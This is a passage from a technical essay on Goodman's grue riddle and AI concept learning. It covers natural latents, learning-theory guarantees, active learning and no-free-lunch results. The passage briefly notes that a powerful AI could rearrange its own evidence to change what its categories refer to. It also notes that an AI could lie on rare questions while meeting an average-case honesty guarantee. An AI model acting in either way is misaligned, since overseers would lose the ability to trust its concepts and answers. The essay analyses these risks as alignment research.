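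The measure therefore separates green from grue by what happens when the clock is wrong, because the camera still responds to the colour in those cases. We know this from the physics of cameras, but a learner has almost no data about it if the clock is almost never wrong.

Armstrong expected that the variance would never be exactly zero in practice, because somebody will always write a sentence that links a stone's colour to the time without stating either. He found no principled way to decide how much variance to allow. He also warned that people, or a powerful AI, could change which categories pass the test. They could hide everything in boxes, smash the clocks and install detectors that respond to whatever is currently bleen. It would then be easy to learn that an object is bleen but hard to learn that it is blue. Such a definition is risky in a system that can rearrange its own evidence,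 because the system could change what its categories refer to without anyone editing its program.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the fact that people share concepts. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. One explanation is that the world makes some concepts stand out to any learner. Another is that babies and their parents agree because they have similar eyes and brains. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which the first explanation would provably hold.

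They study latent variables, which are quantities, such as the bias of a die, that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, however he has organised his model.

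The observations come in at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, the parts tell us nothing more about each other. The variable accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: each part is enough, by itself, to determine the variable.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, every part has the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring any part. Once we know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one part gives us almost no further information about the motion in a distant part.

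The main theorem is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines every variable R that satisfies redundancy. We can compute R from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, so the two parts share it. M accounts for everything they share, so M must contain R.

The theorem survives small errors in both conditions. Write $H(R\mid M)$ for the uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains on average when we know M. Write $I(X_1;X_2\mid M)$ for the information that the two parts still carry about each other when we know M. If this second quantity is at most $\varepsilon_{med}$, and each part leaves at most $\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about R, then

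$$H(R\mid M)\le \varepsilon_{med}+2\varepsilon_{red}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof. For two parts, the algebra can be as short as this:

$$H(R\mid M) = I(R;X_1\mid M)+H(R\mid M,X_1)\le I(R;X_1\mid M)+\varepsilon_{red},$$

$$I(R;X_1\mid M)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid M)+I(R;X_1\mid X_2,M)\le \varepsilon_{med}+\varepsilon_{red}.$$

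The first line splits the uncertainty about R into what $X_1$ would remove and what it would leave. The second bounds what $X_1$ would remove, using the fact that $X_2$ already nearly determines R.

Suppose that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, make the same predictions about them, and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, Bob's is guaranteed to determine it. Redundancy is necessary for this guarantee of translation because Bob might use the whole of $X_1$ or the whole of $X_2$ as his variable, since either trivially accounts for anything the two parts share. Alice's variable therefore has to be computable from either part alone.

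### Green and grue as latent variables

In the stone example, let each part consist of undated views. Colour satisfies mediation exactly, because the errors in different views are independent. Redundancy is poor if each part is a single view. One view leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so the theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the colour, which has only one bit to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts. With nine views in each part, a part leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so any variable that fully explains the connection between the two parts determines the colour to within about 0.01 bits.

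Grue fails both conditions here. Neither batch carries any information about whether the stone is grue, and even if we knew that it was, the colours in one batch would still predict the colours in the other.

The theorem also covers a learner that uses Goodman's vocabulary. Suppose Bob describes each stone by whether it is grue and by the period. Together, these two facts satisfy mediation, so the theorem guarantees that we can recover Alice's concept of colour from them. In this case, we can do so by reading Goodman's table from right to left.

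If the views have date stamps, both batches reveal the period as well as the colour. Colour alone no longer satisfies mediation, because the batches also share a date. The natural latent is now the pair "colour and period". But the pair "grue or bleen, and period" is also natural, since each pair determines the other. Two natural latents over the same parts always determine each other in this way. The theorem therefore identifies four possible states of the stone and the calendar, but it gives no reason to describe them in terms of green and blue rather than grue and bleen.

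John Wentworth acknowledges this gap in general terms in *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of his research with Lorell. He writes that natural latents reveal a good deal about what information a high-level description must contain but much less about how to represent it. He lists natural representations among the open problems, along with the laws that connect the variables, and reports that he and Lorell have shifted their main effort from natural latents to finding the next step.

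A further difficulty arises when the parts lie on either side of t. Let $X_1$ be a batch of emeralds examined before t, and $X_2$ a batch from the same mine dug up after t. Both learners expect each batch to be all one colour, but neither knows which colour. Alice expects the second batch to match the first, so her natural latent is the colour of the mine's emeralds. Bob expects the second batch to have the opposite colour, so his natural latent is whether the mine's emeralds are grue or bleen. Each learner could read their own latent from either batch, and under that learner's predictions it satisfies mediation and redundancy perfectly.

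The translation theorem cannot settle the dispute between the two learners, because it assumes that they make the same predictions about both parts, and they do not. They agree only about what has been observed up to t. Natural latents are a way to extract concepts from a probability distribution that already covers the unexamined cases, whereas Goodman's riddle is about how to choose that distribution. A designer who already trusts a system's predictions can use the theory to find the variables behind them, but the theory gives no independent reason to trust those predictions.

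### Who divides the evidence into parts

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observations in the same way. This matters because Goodman's symmetry applies to the parts too. Suppose that two accurate cameras photograph a stone and a clock shows the period. We would naturally treat the first camera's reading as one part, and the second camera's reading together with the clock as the other. A grue speaker records the same three facts differently.

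| | First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our division | Green or blue at camera 1 | Green or blue at camera 2, and the period | Green or blue |
| Grue speaker's division | Grue or bleen at camera 1 | Grue or bleen at camera 2, and the period | Grue or bleen |

We can work out either record from the other, so they contain the same information. But in our division, each part reveals the stone's colour and only one reveals whether it is grue. In the grue speaker's division, the reverse is true. The two conditions therefore pick out green in our division and grue in the grue speaker's.

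A good reply is that camera 1 is a physical object in a definite place, and nobody there could work out the grue speaker's first part without a clock. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, and dividing the evidence by location seems far less arbitrary than dividing it by colour words. But their mathematics does not require this separation, so restricting the parts to physical locations is an extra premise. I doubt anyone would object to it for cameras and gases, but it is less clear what the separate places would be for a system that reads text.

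Condensation, a more general theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, starts from a similar premise. *Research directions in condensation* describes it as a mathematical theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. It allows many latent variables, each attached to the observations it influences. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives the example of 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that the clusters share. A score penalises models that attach information to observations it does not affect. Two models with perfect scores must agree on each variable taken together with the more general variables above it. The agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. But someone has to choose the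 observed variables before models can be scored, and a grue speaker would choose different ones.

### When learners only nearly agree

Real learners never make exactly the same predictions, and the translation result does not hold in general when predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One learner is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

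The learners are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view. But the first learner's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while the second learner's is empty because it treats input and output as unrelated. Being close by this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that learners have similar natural latents.

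Some readers of the post doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and that neuroscientists who read about it ought to change their concepts a great deal. This seems right about how concepts should behave, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to check a system's concepts once and rely on them afterwards, since the system could replace them after seeing a short piece of evidence. The post offers a partial fix by constructing the latent variable in a way that keeps the two learners' versions closer together, but the guarantee weakens as the number of observed parts grows, and the post calls the bound mediocre.

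The definition in *Natural Latents* requires each part to determine the latent variable, at least approximately. An earlier, looser definition allowed the variable to contain some randomness of its own. The developers believed they had proved that whenever a variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, so the stricter definition would lose nothing. They later reported in a note on the forum version that the proof had a "fatal flaw" and that the question is still open. The paper's theorems do not depend on this result, but they may apply to fewer situations than the developers had hoped.

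### Natural variables and the ones people care about

Even where natural latents exist, there may be too many of them. In Robert Adragna's example, "dog" is a natural latent over a whole collection of dogs, but whatever the dogs with three legs and grey fur have in common is also a natural latent over that subset, and a collection has an enormous number of subsets. The uniqueness result applies only once someone has fixed the parts, so it does not predict which of these concepts an AI system would learn. Emeralds raise the same problem, since "emeralds examined before t" is a subset of all emeralds.

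The variable people care about may also not be among these natural features. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* observed that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine. Such things fail the redundancy condition, because no part of the evidence reveals them. A plausible example is whether a system would behave well outside its tests, since the natural latent over the test transcripts may be only how the system behaves under testing.

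This affects Wentworth's plan, which is to understand an AI system's internal concepts well enough to find a suitable goal among them, and then to direct the system's search towards it. A reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans only because of how human minds work, and that an AI system with a different kind of mind might have no close counterpart. Energy does not have this problem. Collisions between the molecules of a gas quickly erase every detail except a few quantities such as the total energy, so any observer who wants to predict the gas has to use those quantities. Nobody has shown that there is a comparable reason for every observer to use the concept of love.

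Direct tests of the theory are scarce. In the discussion of the forum version, one of its developers warned that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably confused about it. Work on related methods gives some idea of what a test would involve. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts without assuming what type they are or how they generate the data, provided that the classes of examples are diverse enough. Experiments on synthetic and real data support the result. The examples must be diverse in the right way, however. Separating green from grue would require examples from both before and after t, so emeralds and sapphires collected only before t would not be enough, however much they differed in other respects.

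*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a method that looks for high-level variables in low-level measurements without an expert to propose them. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and on a small neural network trained on a divisibility task. The variables it found in the network had an average correlation of 0.80 with one of the concepts the network was expected to use. For two others, a different measure of agreement gave 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. The paper calls the weaker scores hard to interpret, because the network might have solved the task another way, for instance with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Such a shortcut would be a grue-like rule, with a million in place of t. The paper proposes changing the discovered variables inside a network to see whether its output changes as expected,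 which would test the variables' effects as well as their correlations.

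## What grue-like hypotheses do to learning guarantees

A shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million will pass every test on smaller numbers. Statistical learning theory can deal with such rules without anyone having to find them, because its theorems limit how often a learner will be wrong, whichever rule in its hypothesis class is true. In her essay on robust concept learning, Jessica Taylor considers whether such theorems could guarantee that an AI system has learned a moral concept correctly. She was responding to an argument that labelled examples alone cannot convey such concepts reliably.

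### Magical categories

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent system would recognise expressions better than people do, so a molecular picture would not fool it. Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* (2008).

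Yudkowsky agrees that the machine could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, since even a program that compares two images pixel by pixel can do that. The important question is which images it will count as smiles. Suppose it is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Both "human smile" and a broader concept that includes molecular smiley faces fit these labels. People reject the broader concept because of what they want the machine to do, and the training images contain no information about that.

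He also counts the possible ways to classify black-and-white images. An image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them into positive and negative. A few labelled images cannot single out one of these ways, just as three observations could not single out a function in the arithmetic example. Whether a particular learner will choose badly depends on its inductive bias, as Yudkowsky says, so the count alone doesn't show that it will.

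He illustrates the danger with a story that may not be true and whose source he has never found. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then correctly classifies all 100 of the other photos they had held back. But the network does no better than chance on the army's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

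By ordinary statistical standards, the researchers had good evidence that the network was accurate on photos like theirs. If it had been wrong on 3% or more of such photos, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row would have been less than 5%, since $0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$. The network was accurate on those photos, but in them "cloudy" and "contains a tank" coincided, as "green" and "grue" do before t. Yudkowsky concludes that if the real problems differ at all in context from the training problems, "there is no statistical guarantee from past success to future success".

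### One exception among a thousand

Taylor's example of a troublesome class is simple enough to test this against each kind of theorem. Suppose a system can take 1,000 different actions, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and must learn which of them people would approve of. One rule, h, gives a verdict on every action. For each action $x'$ there is also a rule that agrees with h on the other 999 actions and gives the opposite verdict on $x'$:

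$$h_{x'}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the opposite of } h(x) & \text{if } x=x',\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The hypothesis class therefore contains 1,001 rules. If h is true, each of the other rules is grue-like until the learner learns the correct verdict on that rule's exceptional action.

Such rules are easy to make, because a programmer can take any program and add a line that reverses its answer on one input. As Taylor notes, a class of all programs would therefore have this problem.

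### Learning from random samples

In the most familiar kind of guarantee, a learner receives examples of actions drawn at random, each labeled with the right verdict. Some actions may be more likely than others, but the probabilities stay fixed. The learner picks a rule that fits the examples. The rule's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on the next action drawn in the same way.

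How many examples a learner needs depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of its class of rules. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Taylor's class shatters any single action x, because h gives one verdict on it and $h_x$ gives the other. To shatter two actions, the class would need a rule that reverses h on both, and it has none, so its VC dimension is 1. The class of all $2^{1000}$ rules for the 1,000 actions shatters the whole set, so its VC dimension is 1,000.

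A large shattered set is bad for learning. If a class shatters 2,000 inputs and the learner has seen 1,000 of them, every labelling of the other 1,000 still fits the data, so the examples tell the learner nothing about them. A central theorem of the field states that a learner can learn a class of yes-or-no rules from random samples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed to get the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is at most a constant times

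$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Neither the number of inputs nor the number of rules appears in this formula.

We can check this in the example. Suppose the learner uses h unless an example contradicts it, and we accept an error rate of 1%. At most 100 actions can each have a probability of 1% or more. A random sample of 760 examples misses a given one of these with probability at most $0.99^{760}\approx 0.0005$, so the chance of missing at least one is below 5%. With 95% confidence, the learner has seen all of these actions and would know if the true rule made an exception for one of them. If the exception is a rarer action, the learner is wrong less than 1% of the time.

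The same 760 examples would be enough for a million actions, or infinitely many. If all 1,000 actions are equally likely, the learner needs no examples, because h is wrong on at most 0.1% of cases whichever rule is true. The guarantee can hold even if the learner hasn't detected the exception, because a mistake on a rare action hardly affects the error rate.

The low VC dimension depends on allowing only one exception per rule. Suppose h approves every action, and the designers let the learner combine rules by approving only the actions that all of them approve. Combining $h_3$ and $h_{17}$ gives a rule with two exceptions, and combining more rules can produce any set of exceptions. The class grows to all $2^{1000}$ rules, and its VC dimension rises from 1 to 1,000. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) cites a general theorem by Steve Hanneke that covers this case.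 The theorem equates the smallest VC dimension that a class can have after such an enlargement with the largest number of one-point exceptions around the rule that always answers yes.

### When the cases change

The calculation assumed that each action is as likely to come up in use as in training. Suppose instead that action 1,000 is shutting down a power grid, which never came up in training but does in use. If people's true rule makes its exception there, the learner that relies on h has an error rate of zero in training but is wrong every time action 1,000 comes up in use.

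A mild shift does less damage. If no action is more than $c$ times as likely in use as it was in training, then an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in training can rise to at most $c\varepsilon$ in use. With $c = 5$, for example, 1% can rise to at most 5%. But if an action had probability zero in training and can come up in use, no value of $c$ meets this condition, so the bound doesn't apply.

A small VC dimension does not exclude grue-like hypotheses. A class can contain only Goodman's two hypotheses, h and g, where g agrees with h on every case before t and gives the opposite verdict on every case after it. This class shatters any single case after t, but two rules cannot produce the four labellings needed to shatter a pair, so its VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with two different rules. If all the training cases come from before t, both rules have zero training error, but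 one of them is wrong on every case after t. VC dimension measures how many different labellings a class can produce. It does not measure whether the rules disagree on cases like those in training or on quite different ones.

To keep the guarantee when the cases change, we would need a no-grue assumption that links the two sets of cases: any two rules in the class that almost always agree in training must also almost always agree in use. In symbols, for all rules f and f′ in H,

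$$P_{\text{train}}(f\neq f')\le\varepsilon\quad\text{implies}\quad P_{\text{use}}(f\neq f')\le\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate we would accept in use. When nothing shifts, this holds automatically with $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon$. When something does, whether it holds depends on the class and the shift together. "Cloudy" and "contains a tank" violate it for the army's photos, but would satisfy it for new photos taken on the same days.

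### Learning one case at a time

Online learning has no separate training phase. On each round the system judges an action and is then told the correct verdict. The theory makes no assumption about which actions come up, and even allows an adversary to choose them, so distribution shift is no longer an obstacle. In the simplest version, the only assumption is that the true rule is in the class.

In Taylor's class, a learner that predicts with h makes at most one mistake. If h is true, it makes none. If $h_{x'}$ is true, the learner is right until $x'$ comes up. Its mistake on $x'$ eliminates every rule except $h_{x'}$, so it switches to that rule and makes no more mistakes.

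This depends on the learner's preference for $h$. A learner that adopts any rule that fits the data might start with $h_1$, get action 1 wrong, switch to $h_2$, get action 2 wrong, and so on. If $h$ is true, this learner can make 1,000 mistakes. With enough random samples, by contrast, any rule that fits is good enough.

A learner can also do well without knowing in advance which rule is the base rule. An algorithm called Halving predicts whatever most of the surviving rules predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so Halving makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes. Topics in Learning Theory's *Week 2* (2026), a set of lecture notes, starts from this bound. For 1,001 rules the bound allows nine mistakes. In Taylor's class Halving makes at most one, because only one rule disagrees with h on any given action. The 1,000 exceptions therefore never form a majority against h. If the class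 contained many rules that all reversed at the same t, they could form a majority against h there.

Taylor warns that this one mistake could fall on a pivotal decision. Suppose the system gives a million correct routine verdicts before it has to decide about the power grid, where the true rule makes its exception. It will get that decision wrong, but its overall error rate will be below one in a million, which the theorem allows.

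When no rule in the class is perfect, theorists compare the learner with the best one and call the number of extra mistakes its regret. A learner that chooses among the $|H|$ rules partly at random can keep its expected regret over $T$ rounds below $\sqrt{2T\ln|H|}$. For 1,001 rules and a million rounds, this limit is about 3,700 extra mistakes, or 0.37% of rounds. The limit on average regret per round shrinks as $T$ grows, but it does not restrict when the extra mistakes occur.

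*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same limitation for current systems. Training a system continually on the cases it meets reduces distribution shift, but this guarantees only average performance, so single errors can still occur. One possible remedy, which the agenda lists as an open problem, is to apply similar techniques to actions while the system is still considering them. In the example, the system would then make its one mistake about a proposed shutdown, and someone could correct it before the system acted.

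The online guarantee covers pivotal decisions only if the no-grue assumption constrains the order of events. By the time a pivotal decision arrives, all the rules that still fit the data must agree about it, or those that disagree must have negligible prior weight. So any rule with enough prior weight to matter that would make a wrong prediction about the power grid must already have made one about something less important. One-point exceptions violate this condition whenever the pivotal action comes up for the first time.

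### Choosing the questions

Active learning is meant to make the mistakes happen earlier. The learner looks for cases on which its remaining rules disagree and asks a person for the right answer. In the best case, the rules are split about evenly between yes and no, so each answer eliminates about half of them.

Suppose people approve of actions up to some level of risk and disapprove of everything riskier. If we number the 1,000 actions in order of risk, there are 1,001 possible cut-offs, counting the two at the ends, and so 1,001 possible rules. The learner first asks about action 500. If people approve, the cut-off must be higher, and the learner next asks about an action near 750. Since $\log_2 1{,}001$ is just under 10, ten questions are enough to find the cut-off.

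Taylor's class also has 1,001 rules, but if h is true, each question eliminates only one of them. If the learner asks about action 1 and people agree with h, this eliminates only $h_1$, and asking about action 2 then eliminates only $h_2$. The learner therefore needs 1,000 questions to rule out all the alternatives.

The two classes have the same number of rules and the same VC dimension, but they differ in how easy they are to learn in other ways:

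| For 1,000 actions | One cut-off | At most one exception to h | Every possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 1,001 | 1,001 | 2<sup>1000</sup> |
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Most mistakes by the best online learner | 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Questions needed to be certain of the rule | 10 | up to 1,000 | 1,000 |

In online learning, where only the number of mistakes counts, the class with exceptions is easier to learn than the class with cut-offs. But when the learner has to be certain of the rule, the class with exceptions is as hard to learn as the class of every possible rule.

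Some of those 1,000 questions only confirm the learner's current hypothesis. If h is true, a learner that starts with h already has the right rule, but it can confirm this only by checking every action. By contrast, it could confirm a proposed cut-off with just two questions, one about the action on each side.

A prior gives only limited help. If all 1,001 rules start with equal probability, the probability of h is only 1/101 after 900 answers that agree with it, and 1/2 after 999. If h instead starts at 99% and the exceptions share the remaining 1% equally, the learner still needs 901 such answers to raise the probability of h to 99.9%. Taylor suggests that a preference for short descriptions might justify favouring h from the start, but says she doesn't know whether this would work.

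Asking about many actions at once would reduce the number of questions, but each answer would take more work. The question "Is h right about all of actions 1 to 500?" splits the exceptions evenly, but a person could answer it reliably only after checking all 500 actions.

The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta had already described the general structure in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) as a star, with h at the centre and a spoke leading to each rival. If the rivals differ from h on separate sets of cases, each question can rule out only one of them, so ruling out N rivals takes N questions, even with plenty of unlabelled cases to choose from.

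A class doesn't have to be contrived to contain a star. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the cases lie around a circle and each rule divides them with a straight line. One line leaves the whole circle on the positive side, while each of its 100 rivals cuts off a different slice containing 1% of the cases, so telling the rules apart takes about 100 questions. If the true line divides the circle into two large parts, a few random questions will find a case on each side, and the learner can then locate the two boundaries by repeated halving. The same class can therefore be easy or hard to learn, depending on how rare the less common answer is.

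Dasgupta also shows how to reduce the number of questions that a class like this requires. He extends the example to three dimensions and adds a small number of cases from a second circle, and the troublesome rules divide these added cases in half. By asking about them first, the learner can locate the boundaries with few questions. The equivalent in Taylor's class would be to add ten test cases on which each rule gives a different pattern of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of the 1,001 rules its own, so ten questions would identify the true rule.

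A guarantee for active learning therefore needs a no-grue assumption about detectability, namely that some available question will always eliminate a substantial share of the remaining rules. Rules with exceptions are acceptable if the exceptions also affect the rules' answers elsewhere, as they do with the ten extra cases. A rule that misjudges the power grid would also have to give unusual answers in some case that people can examine safely. Taylor hopes for a class that satisfies this assumption and is still general enough to include the right concept, but making a class more general tends to make the assumption harder to satisfy.

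### Average case and worst case

The three kinds of guarantee differ in what they count as success. An average-case guarantee limits how often a learner is wrong, so each case counts in proportion to how often it comes up. A worst-case guarantee requires the learner to be right on every case. If f is the learner's rule, $f^*$ is the true one, and the bracket equals 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, the two errors are

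$$\text{average error}=\sum_x P(x)\,[f(x)\neq f^*(x)],\qquad \text{worst-case error}=\max_x\,[f(x)\neq f^*(x)].$$

If h is true and the learner adopts $h_{x'}$, its average error is the probability of $x'$, which may be tiny, but its worst-case error is 1.

The number of questions active learning needs depends on which of these we care about. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) measure the difficulty of a class by its star number, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input in the set, a rule that disagrees with the base rule on that input alone within the set. The star number is 1,000 for Taylor's class and 2 for the class of cut-offs. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, but it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

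Hanneke and Yang prove that when answers are always correct, the number of questions needed to bring the average error down to $\varepsilon$ is at least of the order of

$$\min\{\text{star number},\,1/\varepsilon\}$$

if the probabilities of the cases are as unfavourable as possible. For Taylor's class this is 10 if we tolerate an error rate of 10%, 100 if we tolerate 1%, and 1,000 if we tolerate 0.1% or less. (The theorem fixes these figures only up to a constant factor.) At 1%, the hardest situation is one in which about 100 actions each come up about 1% of the time, because the learner then has to check most of them and can ignore the rest. Tolerating some error saves questions by leaving rare exceptions unchecked.

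This tradeoff is reasonable for a film recommender, but less so when a mistake on a rare case does great harm. Suppose the decision about the power grid comes up once in a million cases, and a mistake there does ten million times as much harm as a mistake on a routine case. A system that is wrong only about the grid then does ten times as much expected harm as one that is wrong about every routine case and right about the grid. One can weight the average error by harm, but only if somebody knows in advance which cases are the harmful ones to get wrong.

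AISI also notes that average-case safety arguments give little assurance if an attacker can push a system into rare but unsafe states, since the attacker then decides how often those states occur. In its agenda, AISI similarly criticizes some forms of debate, in which AI systems examine one another's arguments to help people judge their answers. Proofs about one such method show that a property such as honesty holds in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, a system would meet this standard if it answered 999 of 1,000 equally likely questions honestly and lied in answer to the other one.

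Excluding very narrow exceptions from the hypothesis class can bring us closer to a worst-case guarantee. Hanneke and Yang analyze this for rules that answer yes inside some interval of numbers and no outside it. If intervals can be arbitrarily narrow, the star number is infinite, because each interval can pick out a single point. If inputs run from 0 to 1 and every interval must be at least 0.01 wide, the star number is between 200 and 202. The VC dimension is 2 in both cases. The minimum width is a no-grue assumption about the hypothesis class, and we can calculate its effect here.

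But the width of an exception depends on how we describe the inputs. Inputs that are adjacent when ordered by one feature may be scattered when ordered by another, so a single wide exception can become many narrow ones. An assumption about the class therefore depends on an assumption about the features, and a designer would need some reason to think that real exceptions are wide in the features the system uses.

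A minimum width does not exclude grue itself either, because a rule that reverses everything after t has a very wide exception. In principle an active learner can tell h from g with one question about a case after t, but somebody has to be able to answer it. Nobody before t can look at an emerald that miners will dig up later. People can sometimes judge a moral case before it arises, which gives a learner of moral concepts an advantage over the gem dealer. Yudkowsky gives an example where this seems doubtful. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a system whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because the Greeks had never had to consider such a patient. An active learner could have asked them, but it is hard to say whether their answer would have been the right label.

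## Whether one hypothesis class can serve every problem

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Taylor's essay, suspected that its argument depended mostly on the choice of H. Taylor agreed and replied that the main problem with active learning is that H is either hard to split evenly or not very general.

She illustrated this with an imagined conversation. A system starts with four hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, QALYs are good, and QALYs are bad. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health.) It asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the programmer's "yes" eliminates "cancer is good" and "QALYs are bad". It then asks whether killing everyone is good. That would end cancer, so the programmer's "no" eliminates "cancer is bad" and leaves only "QALYs are good". Two questions are enough because H is so small. But Taylor said the method works very badly if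 H does not contain the hypothesis we want. If H does contain it, and nobody eliminates it by accident, the system either finds it or reports that it is still uncertain.

A designer who worries about leaving out the right rule will want a larger H. Ideally, one class would be general enough for every problem, so nobody would have to decide in advance which rules to exclude as grue-like. Whether a learner can succeed with such a class depends on how we define success.

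### A class that allows exceptions

A general hypothesis class H should allow exceptions to a rule. Suppose that whenever H contains a rule, H also contains every rule that differs from the first on only finitely many inputs. The class of all programs has this property.

Now choose any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and any yes-or-no labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for them. If h is in H, then so is

$$h'(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x=x_i \text{ for some } i,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

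H therefore contains a rule for every way of labelling the m inputs, which means it shatters them. This holds for any m, so if there are infinitely many possible inputs, H has infinite VC dimension.

This can happen even when the class is not enormous. Suppose the class contains a rule h and every rule that differs from h on finitely many inputs. If the inputs are whole numbers, all these rules fit in one endless list, but the VC dimension is still infinite. If we allow up to k exceptions to h, instead of the one in Taylor's class, the VC dimension is k, and the number of examples in the guarantee for random samples grows with k. With no limit on the number of exceptions, no single number of examples is enough for every possible true rule in H and every probability distribution over inputs, so there is no uniform sample bound.

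### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem explains why no single hypothesis class can serve every problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) compares several versions of it. In the version from a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the number of examples a learner sees is at most half the number of possible inputs. For every learner, there is then a situation in which its expected error rate is at least 1/4, although another learner would make no errors in that situation.

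The proof is short. Choose 2n inputs, make them equally likely, and consider all $2^{2n}$ ways of labelling them. After n examples, at least n of the inputs are still unseen. Let x be one of these. The labellings come in pairs that agree everywhere except at x. Both members of a pair give the learner the same data, so the learner gives the same verdict on x in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Averaged over all the labellings, its error rate on unseen inputs is therefore exactly 1/2. Unseen inputs make up at least half of the total, so

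$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14.$$

If the learner's expected error, averaged over the labellings, is at least 1/4, then it is at least 1/4 for some labelling. A second learner that ignores the data and always answers with that labelling makes no errors when it is the correct one.

The theorem's bound of 1/4 is conservative. Suppose H contains every rule for 1,000 equally likely actions, and a learner sees 500 random examples. The chance that the sample misses a given action is $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$. Averaged over all the rules, the learner gets at least half of the unseen actions wrong, so its error rate is at least 30%. The theorem also limits how often a lucky sample can help, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If its expected value is at least 1/4, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

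The proof uses only labellings of 2n inputs, and a class closed under finite exceptions contains all of them. Suppose someone claims that ten million examples can bring the expected error below 20% for every rule in such a class. If we choose twenty million inputs, the theorem gives a rule in the class for which the expected error is at least 25%. Sterkenburg notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that the textbook therefore uses the no-free-lunch theorem to prove that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable.

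### A pattern that defeats a given machine

Most of the labellings in that proof look like random noise, but assuming that nature follows some rule a computer could calculate is not enough to make one learner work for every problem. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no single machine can learn every such rule, even with no fixed limit on the number of examples and a requirement only that it eventually stop making mistakes.

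In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) quotes and extends Putnam's argument. Let T be a machine that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, after each digit, predicts the next. T succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. We can build a sequence on which T fails by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction, so that every prediction is wrong. The sequence still follows a rule, since anyone with a copy of T can compute it.

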